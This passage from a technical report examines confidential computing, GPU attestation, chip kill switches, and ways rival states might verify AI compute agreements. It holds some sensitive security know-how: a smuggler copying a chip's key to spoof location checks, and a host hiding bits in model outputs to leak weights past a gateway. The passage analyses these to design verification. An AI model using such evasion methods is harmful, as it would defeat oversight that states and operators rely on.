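| Service | Virtual firmware | What the customer can learn about the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, AMD processors | Closed source | Microsoft's closed software measures the operating system |
| Azure containers, AMD | Closed source | The report covers the customer's rules, but Microsoft's closed software enforces them |
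| AWS, AMD | Open source | The hardware report doesn't cover the operating system |
| Google Cloud, AMD | Closed source | The hardware report doesn't cover the operating system |
| Google Cloud, Intel | Closed source | Google's closed firmware measures the operating system |

On Azure's standard confidential machines, a closed-source layer sits between the customer's operating system and the processor. It requests one attestation report when the machine starts and stores it. The customer can read the stored report but can't add a nonce, and so can't get a fresh report from the hardware. Microsoft also offers its own verifier to check reports. It runs in a TEE and can attest itself, but its code is closed and the only reference value for it comes from Microsoft.

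Azure's container service passes on attestation reports directly from the hardware. The customer writes a policy listing the permitted containers and commands, and the report includes the policy's hash. The hash shows which policy Microsoft's software received, but not whether the software enforces it, because nobody outside Microsoft can check that software.

AWS publishes its firmware's source code, and it was the only provider whose launch measurement outsiders could reproduce. But the measurement covers only the firmware. An AWS tool modifies the customer's operating system image before launch, and the customer can't download the modified version to inspect it. The measurement also stayed the same when Eisoldt and colleagues configured secure boot, which restricts startup to signed software. AWS's reports are signed with a key that belongs to the provider as a whole, so that AWS can move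 virtual machines between servers. A customer therefore can't check the chip's ID against a list, as the ministry can with its own processors.

Google's customers can check the firmware's measurement only against a value that Google publishes. Of the five services, only Google's Intel service had startup measurements that could identify the customer's own machine, because Intel's extra registers also record the operating system. But Google's firmware fills those registers, so a customer who doubts the firmware has to doubt the records too.

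Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that customers have to trust the provider in all five services, which makes using the services, strictly speaking, superfluous. That is fair for a customer who fears an order to the whole company, because the company can change the firmware. It is too harsh for a customer worried only about a single dishonest engineer, because an engineer who can copy a server's memory but can't publish new firmware would still get only encrypted data.

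Cloud providers may keep this control for several reasons. Laws such as the CLOUD Act can oblige a provider to hand over data, and some customers lack the skill to supply their own firmware. Other customers don't mind the provider having control. For example, banks that search their combined records for money laundering mostly want to hide their data from each other and may regard the cloud provider as neutral.

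Some of the gaps have narrowed since the study. At the time, Microsoft was developing OpenHCL, an open-source version of its closed layer, but not using it in these services. It has since brought OpenHCL to newer machines with Intel processors. Publishing the source helps most if customers can build it themselves and get the hash that appears in their reports. In September 2025, AWS introduced "attestable" machine images, whose expected hash a customer can calculate in advance. This fills in the missing measurement of the operating system, but an AWS component outside the virtual machine takes that measurement.

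### Which attackers ANSSI thinks it stops

ANSSI reviewed the technology in October 2025, seven months after the study, and found that no cloud provider let customers audit the complete startup of a confidential virtual machine. It also sorted possible attackers into four types.

| Attacker | ANSSI's view |
|---|---|
| Another customer on the same server | Ordinary virtual machines should be enough, but a TEE is a useful extra layer |
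| A malicious administrator | A TEE makes attacks harder but can't be relied on against targeted, active ones |
| Someone with physical access to the server | Outside what the hardware makers promise to resist |
| The manufacturer, its suppliers, or anyone able to coerce them | Outside what the technology can protect against |

The technology's main purpose is to keep administrators out, but ANSSI says it does so only under two conditions. The customer must attest everything inside the virtual machine, which the cloud services didn't allow, and the software inside must withstand a hostile host. An ordinary operating system trusts the hardware it runs on, but in a confidential virtual machine an attacker may imitate that hardware and send false signals. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections this way over the past ten years. No evaluation scheme under Common Criteria, the international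 standard for certifying security products, covers this use yet.

Many customers also expose their data to the provider through its other services. A confidential virtual machine might store its results in the provider's database, take its keys from the provider's key service and run the provider's monitoring program. ANSSI considers most of the benefit lost in such cases. It also warns about "confidential services", which a provider runs in its own TEEs and shares among customers. A customer can never meaningfully attest these services, so it should treat them as cautiously as the ordinary versions.

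ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is not enough on its own to meet section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, the part of the French standard that deals with non-European law. This is largely because of the attackers ANSSI considers. A provider under orders from a foreign government controls the administrators and the building, and the same government may be able to coerce the chip's manufacturer. Section 19.6 also limits non-European ownership of a provider and requires the provider to be able to operate independently, and no processor feature can meet either requirement.

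ANSSI still advises customers to turn on confidential computing where it is available. It advises those who consider their provider hostile to switch to one they trust, or to use dedicated hardware in a building they control, with confidential computing as an additional defence. The ministry's setup is close to the second option. On its own servers, it can install firmware it built itself and measure every later step of the startup, although ANSSI warns that this takes expert engineers.

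### Physical attacks and the chip makers' reply

Researchers have used physical attacks to extract attestation keys from server processors. Anyone with such a key can sign a report that makes any false claim about what software is running, and the report will pass every cryptographic check.

AMD and Intel say that attacks requiring physical access are outside the threat model for these products, and they leave it to the data centre to keep attackers away from the machines. This is reasonable for a company that rents from a large, well-guarded cloud and is worried about intruders, but it doesn't help if the company is worried about the cloud provider itself, because the provider employs the people who guard the machines.

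At the ministry, both the operator and the data centre's staff have physical access to the servers. The ministry's list of approved chip IDs protects it against keys stolen from processors elsewhere, but not against a key taken from one of its own eight servers. A report signed with a key from elsewhere would show an ID that isn't on the list. The assessor should therefore treat physical security as part of the attestation evidence, and ask to see the room's access records, camera coverage and seals, and the history of any server that left the room for repair.

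### NVIDIA's part in every GPU check

Even with its own verifier, the ministry depends on NVIDIA for certificates, reference values and revocation information. NVIDIA runs a separate online service for certificate status, which its *API Documentation* describes as real-time.

Each status request identifies the certificate the verifier is checking. According to the privacy notice for its reference-value service, NVIDIA uses the IP addresses and GPU identities it collects for attestation, security and troubleshooting. It deletes them when it no longer needs them for those purposes, but the notice gives no fixed period. If the ministry attests all 64 GPUs each morning, NVIDIA could learn roughly where they are, how many there are and when the working day starts, but it would not see any prompts.

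| Option | What NVIDIA receives | If NVIDIA's services go silent |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's cloud verifier | The GPUs' attestation evidence | No result |
| Local verifier | Requests for reference files and certificate status | Checks succeed only while stored copies are valid |
| Trust Outpost | Depends on how the site refreshes its stored copies | Checks can continue from copies held on site, for as long as those remain valid |

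The name "local verifier" can mislead a buyer. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* explains that the verifier compares values on the customer's machine but still gets reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA's cloud. Intel describes the same arrangement for its own attestation service, which can run an NVIDIA verifier locally. On a network with no outside connection, a check can fail just because the status request times out.

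NVIDIA's Trust Outpost stores reference values and status replies on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for sites with strict data-sovereignty rules or no outside connection, but customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it. The ministry should find out how long the stored copies stay valid, how to get new ones into an isolated room, and whether it could keep using the product if the agreement ended. A US order forbidding NVIDIA to serve the country could end both the agreement and the supply of new copies.

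### If NVIDIA revokes a certificate or stops answering

A certificate's status has no effect on the GPU. The verifier reads the status, and the ministry's key-release service decides how to act on it. A running model therefore continues unless the ministry's own software checks the status again and stops it. The problem arises when the model has to restart after the nightly shutdown.

| Event | What happens the next morning under a strict rule |
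|---|---|
| NVIDIA revokes one GPU's certificate | One server gets no key, so 8 of the 64 GPUs are unavailable |
| NVIDIA revokes a certificate higher in the chain | Every GPU whose chain includes it fails, possibly all 64 |
| NVIDIA revokes the certificate for a reference file | Every GPU that needs that file fails until the ministry installs a version with a valid one |
| The status service goes silent | All 64 fail once the stored replies expire |

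How soon the last case takes effect depends on how long the verifier keeps stored replies. Each reply can give a time for the next update. According to NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*, the verifier in NVIDIA's attestation software keeps a reply until that time or until the operator's limit runs out, whichever comes first.

Suppose the operator lets the verifier use a reply for seven days, but each reply gives a next-update time 24 hours later. The verifier gets its last reply at 7:00 on Monday, and NVIDIA's service stops responding at noon. When the model needs its key at 7:30 on Tuesday, the reply has been out of date for half an hour, despite the operator's seven-day setting. An assessor can find the actual time limit by reading the next-update date in a genuine reply, and should add it to the ministry's list of expiry switches.

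If the ministry instead let the model start whenever the status service didn't answer, someone who had stolen a GPU's key could block the ministry's connection to NVIDIA and keep using the key after NVIDIA had discovered the theft. A better rule would treat an unanswered request differently from a revocation. When the status service doesn't answer, the release service could accept the last good reply for 30 days if several custodians approve. If NVIDIA has revoked a certificate, the server should stay off until someone finds out why. NVIDIA might have discovered a stolen key or received a government order, and the status reply alone may not show which.

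As a last resort, the ministry can run the GPUs without confidential mode and give its software the disk keys another way. The ministry's letters would lose their protection against the operator's administrators, but the model would still run. NVIDIA can therefore stop the model through attestation only while the ministry chooses to enforce the check. The ministry has that choice only because it, and not a model's developer, runs the release service.

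### China's dispute with NVIDIA over the H20

All of these switches are in certificates and software, where an assessor can at least look for them. A switch inside the chip would be harder to find. In 2025, one of the world's largest chip buyers accused NVIDIA of having such a switch in its chips.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned NVIDIA to explain the risk of backdoors in its H20 chip and to supply supporting documents. NVIDIA had designed the H20 for Chinese customers to comply with American export limits. The US government blocked its sale in April, which led NVIDIA to take a $4.5 billion charge, then agreed to allow it again about two weeks before the summons.

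The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. It also said that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster later said that a hardware backdoor could allow the H20 to be shut down remotely. Neither published a command that stopped an H20 or identified a part of its design that could receive one.

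NVIDIA denied that its chips contain any backdoor that would let someone remotely access or control them. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that NVIDIA's GPUs have no kill switches and shouldn't have them, because hackers or hostile states would eventually find and use them. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found security flaws. He said features for finding or wiping a lost phone are different because they are optional software that the owner controls.

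The regulator and NVIDIA both had motives for their claims, since China wants its companies to buy domestic chips and NVIDIA wanted to sell the H20. The regulator's argument also has a gap. NVIDIA's ability to build a remote shutdown doesn't show that it put one in the H20, and a proposal in Congress for future chips isn't evidence about a chip already on sale.

But NVIDIA's denial covers only the chips, which is less than a buyer might assume. NVIDIA's licensing software for virtual machines slows a GPU to an idle level when a licence lapses, and the company signs the firmware that its GPUs accept. A deployment that uses the H20 could therefore have a kill switch even if the chip has no backdoors.

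### What it would take to show that a switch is absent

China could have proved its case with a single demonstration, by stopping an H20 that it didn't otherwise control, but NVIDIA had no comparable demonstration to offer.

Reber's denial could be sincere but wrong if a supplier or an intelligence agency had inserted a function he didn't know about. Manuals and circuit diagrams wouldn't rule that out either, because anyone hiding a switch would leave it out.

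No practical test can rule out a hidden switch that stops a chip when it receives one secret 128-bit number. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible numbers, so a tester who tried a trillion every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all, roughly a billion times the age of the universe.

In a design review, engineers read the chip's design files and its firmware's source code, probably at the manufacturer's offices and under a confidentiality agreement. They don't have to understand the whole chip, because a GPU can stop computing only in certain ways, such as losing its clock signal or power, being held in reset, or refusing to load its firmware. The reviewers can trace each of these back to everything that can trigger it. Some triggers will be legitimate, since a GPU has to shut down when it overheats. For each trigger, the reviewers need to know whether an outside signal could set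 it off and who could send that signal.

The review covers the design, which may differ from the chip in the server. Someone at the factory could have altered the chip, or the manufacturer could have shown the reviewers the wrong files. To check this, a laboratory can remove a chip's layers one at a time, photograph them and compare the images with the design. The work is slow because the chips are so complex. The H100, from the same generation as the H20, has 80 billion transistors, and some alterations barely change how the layout looks.

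The inspection also destroys the chip. If a switch is in every GPU of a given model, as China's accusation implied, taking apart one could reveal it. If somebody altered only one of the ministry's 64 GPUs, a laboratory that took apart k of them at random would have a k in 64 chance of finding the altered one. For a 95% chance, it would have to destroy 61 of the 64.

Even a chip that passed both checks could get a kill switch later, through a firmware update signed by NVIDIA. The reviewers should also examine which keys the chip accepts for firmware and whether its owner can refuse an update. They can answer both questions with more confidence than they can rule out a hidden circuit.

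The ministry is unlikely to get a design review from NVIDIA, since 64 GPUs are a small order. A large state or a group of buyers might. States that check each other's hardware under a treaty would face the same problem. The ministry's assessor should record "the GPUs contain no kill switch" as unproven and test narrower, related statements, such as "no message from outside the building can reach a GPU". If that statement holds, whoever built a kill switch could not trigger it remotely, though a hidden timer would still work.

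### The Chip Security Act

The American proposals that China cited were about finding smuggled chips. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters verify where advanced AI chips end up. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has been diverted to a forbidden destination, as far as practicable with techniques feasible on the date of enactment.

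The mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. Commerce could choose periodic inspections at the customer's site or location signals from the chips. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the text doesn't require surprise inspections, so a smuggler who was warned could bring the right chips back for the day. The objection is sound, but the word "periodic" doesn't prevent Commerce from ordering unannounced visits.

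The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine. Foster's account supports the Chinese regulator's claim that location technology was feasible for NVIDIA, but it doesn't concern remote shutdown.

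The bill is not yet law, but it is one of three chip-security bills that the Senate may include in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed its own version of the Act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Rehman expected the final text in December.

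NVIDIA made its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for foreign companies that rent out GPUs before the law required it. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the wider compliance programme is a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. NVIDIA also inspects customers' sites after delivery. Three days after the announcement, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee to answer questions about chips that had reached China.

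### How a location check works

Fleet Intelligence judges location from server telemetry and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The general method of using delays is simple. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and they have to travel both ways, so

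maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's answer in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay an answer but can't speed it up. Forwarding the question from Singapore to a chip in Shenzhen wouldn't help either, because the detour takes time.

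A slow answer is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because cables rarely run straight and networks get congested. A chip 300 kilometres away might take 20 milliseconds to answer. The check therefore needs servers reasonably near every legitimate customer. It also depends on the chip's signing key staying inside the chip. A smuggler who copied the key could have an ordinary computer in Singapore answer for a GPU in Shenzhen.

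Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who uses it. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, raised this problem at a committee hearing, citing reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips could pass every location check. The Commerce Department has issued separate rules on remote access, which NVIDIA says it is applying worldwide.

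A location check lets an outsider observe the chip but not stop it. The ministry's main difficulty is that the check needs a connection. A cluster with every outside cable cut can't answer a signal from Singapore or anywhere else, and NVIDIA couldn't tell it from a smuggled one.

The ministry's current GPUs are already in the country, so the Chip Security Act would probably first affect the ministry when it buys replacements. Inspections would suit an isolated site better than signals, since an inspector can read serial numbers without connecting anything. But under the House committee's version, the Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, and the ministry would have no say.

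## Verifying claims between states

The ministry can give its assessor full access to the server room, but a state that admits inspectors from a rival will be far more careful. It fears that they will steal its models or leave behind a way to switch off its servers. The inspectors fear that the host will show them a compliant system and break the agreement somewhere else, or on the same chips at another time. If one side designed the chips, the other has reason to distrust whatever those chips sign, as China distrusted NVIDIA's H20.

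States might accept inspectors in return for something, such as a rival's promise not to train models above a certain size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements or for ways to check them. The most detailed guide to the checks is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 18 experts. It covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so the ministry's 64 GPUs would be far too few to fall within its scope.

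### From re-running training to Shavit's scheme

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed that developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. Someone else could re-run the training between two copies and check whether the result matched the later copy.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed an arms-control scheme for AI training. AI chips would occasionally record a snapshot of the weights they were working on. Inspectors would read the records from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training history that accounted for the snapshots. Inspectors would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could secretly build up a second stock. In the same year, Choi and colleagues tested ways to detect fake training histories, such as those spliced together from different training runs.

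Shavit's scheme depends on the chips to record their own snapshots accurately, so it is of little use to a state that distrusts the chip maker. This is one reason later work bases its checks on several kinds of evidence.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues split a host's compliance into four claims:

- The host has described its declared work truthfully.
- The declared work is allowed.
- The host's known data centres have done no other large jobs.
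- The host has no hidden data centres.

A host that wants to cheat will do so on the claim that inspectors check least well, so strong checks on three of the claims provide little assurance if the check on the fourth is weak. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four claims.

| Layer | What it could reveal | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
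| Security features in AI chips | Software, models or data that differ from the declaration | Distrusted chip makers, and flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips that the declared work can't explain | Nobody has a complete method for working out from traffic what a cluster did |
| Analog sensors such as power meters, plus re-running samples of the work | Results that don't reproduce, or chips that do more work than the host declared | Wide margins of error |
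| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that a willing employee knows about | A small, loyal team |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between employees' accounts and the declaration | Good liars |
| National intelligence | Any violation, even if the host doesn't cooperate | Counter-intelligence, and findings that other countries can't check |

States could start on the last three soon, because these need no new technology. In a whistleblower programme, for example, the host would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the inspectors guard. Every visit would last the same time, so the host couldn't tell who had talked. Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. But a state could restrict a secret project to a few people and watch them closely, and it will need fewer of them as AI takes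 over engineering work.

The three technical layers are further off. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until there is substantial progress on a list of open problems. They don't estimate how long this would take, but they suggest starting with development and pilot projects, then having the best available hackers attack the systems, and then moving to mass production. Funding was scarce when they wrote. They count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and between $2 million and $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly.

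Hidden data centres are probably the hardest problem, because even a perfect check on one data centre would not reveal others. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-class chips, which need about 10 megawatts and conspicuous cooling equipment. But a hundred such chips fit in a 12-metre container that looks like any other from outside. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million may be truly unaccounted for.

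### Keys and firmware when neither side trusts the chip maker

A chip's maker normally holds the key that signs its firmware. Between rival states, a maker in the host's country could sign firmware that feeds the inspectors false reports, and one in the inspectors' country could sign firmware that copies the host's models.

Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the maker's key and giving inspectors the authority to approve firmware. This would stop the maker from helping the host to cheat. Few hosts would agree, because it would also let the inspectors change the host's software, and so read, observe and stop it.

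Requiring both states to sign firmware seems more acceptable, since neither could then install anything alone. But each could also veto a security patch, so the agreement would have to specify what happens in a deadlock. For example, the last jointly signed version could keep running for 30 days, after which the host would switch the chips off until the two sides agree.

Baker and colleagues point out that key revocation is a common function of cryptographic systems. It is harder on a chip than on a website, however, because manufacturers often burn the earliest startup code permanently into the chip. If that code accepts only the maker's key, nobody can replace the key later. If the designer did allow for replacement, the inspectors should test it. They could pick some chips and confirm that each one rejects both harmless firmware signed with the old key and an attempt to reinstall a version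 from before the change.

Each chip also signs its reports with a private key, and a manufacturer that kept a copy of that key could forge reports without physical access to the chip. Both states would therefore need evidence of how the chip got its key, and ideally new keys would be generated in front of both.

Firmware also helps measure itself, so malicious firmware could hide its presence. To rule this out, a laboratory may have to open some chips and read the startup memory under a microscope. The two states also need reference values for legitimate firmware, and neither will want to trust the other to supply them. Baker and colleagues propose that the states create these values together by simulating a correct startup on a system that keeps each side's secrets from the other.

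### Checking the design of the hardware

Jointly signed firmware is only as trustworthy as the chip it runs on. To check a design that comes from a rival, a laboratory has to establish that:

1. The chip's physical layout matches the layout that the designer disclosed.
2. That layout implements the circuit that the designer disclosed, with nothing added.
3. The disclosed circuit contains no backdoor.

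The third requires a design review. For the first two, the laboratory has to photograph the chip layer by layer. Baker and colleagues propose speeding this up by stripping many copies of the chip to different depths and scanning them at once, or by examining only the part that handles keys and startup.

Sampling works better here than it did at the ministry, which had to worry about a single altered GPU. A state that wants to cheat on a large scale has to alter many GPUs. If 100 of 10,000 are altered, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. At $30,000 per GPU, the sample would cost $9 million.

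If the laboratory finds a flaw in the hardware, it may not be repairable. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that became known in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and startup-security features. They conclude that existing AI chips are unlikely to be secure enough, mainly because the same chip has to do the computing and report on it, and its maker earns money from speed.

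### A gateway without a jointly trusted processor

Separate monitoring equipment avoids much of this trouble. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway for all the traffic that enters and leaves a data centre. Neither state has to trust the other's processors, because each can check what they send. Outgoing traffic goes through these steps:

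1. A device called an active warden overwrites every part of a data packet's header that the host could use to hide a message, such as port numbers. It then releases the packets on a fixed schedule, to prevent signalling by timing.
2. The two states generate the replacement values together. Each side's device commits to a secret string of bits, both reveal their strings, and the result is 1 wherever the two differ. If the host chose 0110 and the inspectors chose 1010, the result is 1100. Neither side can steer it.
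3. A processor on which the inspectors rely hashes the contents of the packets. Only the hashes go to the inspectors.
4. A passive splitter, a piece of optics that divides the light in a fibre, gives the host a copy of everything the inspectors receive. The host can compute the same hashes and spot anything extra.
5. Later the inspectors pick some of the hashes, and the host has to produce the matching data for a secure facility, which checks them without showing them to the inspectors.

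Hashes solve a problem that dates from the Cold War, when American planners wanted unattended seismic sensors on Soviet soil to detect nuclear tests. The Soviets would want to read each message before it left, and the Americans would want proof that nobody had altered it. A digital signature on readable data meets both needs, but Gustavus Simmons showed in the 1980s that some signatures can carry hidden bits. A hash of data that the host already has leaves no room for hidden bits, because only one value is correct.

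The gateway is meant to stop the host from getting the results of secret work out of the data centre, not to prevent the work itself. Some leaks remain, the largest through the model's own answers. Because inference isn't perfectly repeatable, a host could choose between equally plausible words to encode about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making inference exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

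Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Equipment that rival states would rely on will probably take much longer, because nobody has tested the complete design, let alone attacked it with a state's resources.

### A data centre that runs only declared inference

Two rival states might agree that a data centre with 10,000 GPUs will run one declared model and train nothing. Each month the host would declare the hash of the model's weights, the software and its settings, and a record of every request and answer, but keep the contents.

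Attestation shows inspectors which software the servers report having loaded. A report of unapproved software would be strong evidence of a problem, but a clean report is weaker evidence of compliance, at least until both sides trust the chips and their firmware. Attestation is still worth having because it is cheap and covers every server every day.

**Network monitoring** at the edge of the building creates a fixed record of what went in and out, which the host can't later replace with a false one. The connections between servers inside the building are more informative, because training a large model requires huge numbers of chips to exchange data constantly, while many inference systems can work in small groups. The two states could therefore agree to remove the fast links between groups and seal the empty ports. Taps on the remaining links would have to keep random samples rather than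 record everything, since a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds.

**Re-running a sample** shows whether the declared model really gave the declared answers. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspectors check k records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a host falsified one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 records chosen at random would give a 96% chance of catching it, whether the data centre answered a million requests or a billion. For a rerun of a request to match the record exactly, the host must have recorded the random seeds and which requests the system processed together, and both sides must round numbers in the same way.

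The re-running needs its own small cluster. The inspectors would supply and operate its computers so that the host couldn't rig the result. The host would control the room around it, perhaps a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and let out only an agreed amount of information. If the inspectors use the same type of chip as the host, a backdoor in it could compromise their check too. Simulating the chip on trusted hardware would avoid this, but it would cost about 10,000 times as much, according to one expert Baker and colleagues interviewed, so it would work only for a handful of records.

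None of this reveals a second job that the host left out of its records. To find one, the inspectors have to compare the declared work with the data centre's total capacity, which is 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million GPU-hours a month. They use power meters and the model's normal speed to estimate how many of those hours the declared answers needed.

If they can do this to within 5%, the host could still hide 360,000 GPU-hours a month, which is 500 GPUs working full time. At a typical training speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per GPU, those GPUs would do about 5 × 10²³ operations a month. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap training runs, at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The host could reach the lowest cap in about two months and the highest in about 160 years. The power meters could therefore be accurate enough to verify compliance with a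 high cap but not a low one.

More detailed measurements may narrow the margin. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the current that an NVIDIA H200 draws during training, inference and other work, including periods of training hidden inside declared inference. This hidden training is close to the cheating an inspector would worry about here, but the recordings cover only one type of GPU.

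**On-site inspection** supports all the other checks. Inspectors count the chips, look for hidden cables, generators and rooms, and check that the meters and taps are where they should be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as ready to use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Cameras and seals have to cover the time between visits.

Who holds the keys to all this equipment matters as much as what it measures:

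| Key or control | Holder | How the other side protects itself |
|---|---|---|
| Signing of GPU firmware | Both states jointly | Neither can install a version alone |
| Signing of meter readings | The inspectors' device | The host reads every message and opens some of the devices |
| Encryption of prompts, answers and weights | The host | The hashes stop the host from changing the data later |
| Random values for the gateway | Both states jointly | Each contributes half of the input |
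| Power switch | The host | The inspectors can see whether the power is on |

If a single record fails to reproduce, the cause is more likely to be a fault than deliberate cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then take larger samples from the suspicious servers, and only later demand more intrusive access or a temporary shutdown.

### When a monitor becomes a means of control

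In the table, the host controls the power switch, but many proposals would give the inspectors one too. Kill switches appear in four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Three include offline licensing, in which a chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a signed permit. As with the ministry's licence, a state that accepts such permits to prove its good behaviour lets a rival shut down its AI by not issuing the next one.

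Equipment meant only for monitoring can also be dangerous. A power meter with a network connection could receive commands, and a tap could pass on the prompts it intercepts. Four kinds of safeguard could reduce these risks.

A monitor can be connected through a data diode, which *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) describes as a device that is physically able to send data in only one direction, for example over a modified optical fibre. A firewall isn't equivalent, because an attacker who breaks into it can rewrite its rules. A diode that only lets readings out blocks commands to the monitor but doesn't stop leaks, while one that only lets data in stops leaks but doesn't block commands. Baker and colleagues would often disconnect the monitors altogether. Inspectors would then read the logs on site under the host's supervision, but would learn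 about a violation only at the next visit.

One part of Cankaya and colleagues' gateway, the active warden, falls short of this standard. It sits in the line and retransmits every packet, so whoever can switch it off can cut off the data centre. It would be safer for the host to own the warden and for the inspectors to check its output through a passive splitter, which can't interrupt traffic. The gateway also doesn't limit secret messages sent into the data centre, so it wouldn't block hidden commands.

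**Joint approval** would require several parties to agree before anyone enforces the rules through the chips. If the host is one of them, it can block its own punishment, but if it isn't, its rivals may be able to shut it down together. Baker and colleagues describe a way to avoid this problem for licences. A known set of the host's own chips would issue the licences, and the inspectors would monitor all communication with those chips. The inspectors would learn of every licence but couldn't refuse one. The host would keep spare licence-issuing chips in secure places in case of sabotage.

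**Inspection by both sides** covers the monitoring devices as well as the data centre. Both states would use the same simple, published design, and the host would take some of the devices apart. Suppose the inspectors bring 20 power meters, and the host picks ten at random to dismantle and installs the rest. If two of the 20 contain a hidden transmitter, the host has a 76% chance of finding at least one. A state that values the agreement may not want to risk being caught.

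The fourth safeguard comes from nuclear verification, which has dealt with similar distrust for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) closes containers and equipment with seals that show whether anyone has opened them. Seals are easy to accept because they can't transmit anything or stop a reactor. The agency also checks a plant's design during construction to rule out hidden rooms and pipes, and it lets owners examine a random sample of its own devices.

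Information barriers go further by hiding the measurements themselves. Inspectors could confirm that a container holds a real nuclear warhead by measuring its radiation, but the readings would reveal secrets about the design. An information barrier takes the measurement inside a closed box and shows only a red or green light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such systems between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together. Both sides need to examine the electronics, the host to be sure that the box leaks nothing and the inspectors to be sure that the green light is genuine. The cluster that re-runs samples of AI work could likewise report only "match" or "no match".

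The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits, because a data centre can switch from inference to training in minutes, while a sealed warhead stays the same. Repeated tests can also leak secrets, even if each gives only a yes-or-no answer. If the inspectors choose the questions, a thousand answers could reveal up to 1,000 bits, more than enough for an encryption key. The host should therefore limit the number of tests and know what kind of question each one is meant to answer.

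The most useful lesson from the IAEA may be to separate monitoring from enforcement. The agency checks compliance and reports violations, but leaves enforcement to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Two AI powers could likewise keep remote enforcement out of their monitoring equipment. If the checks fail, the host can turn the chips off itself while the inspectors watch. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort, because the host loses all the income from its AI. But both sides can easily confirm the shutdown, and the host can reverse it if the other side breaks the agreement.

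### A promise not to cut off allies

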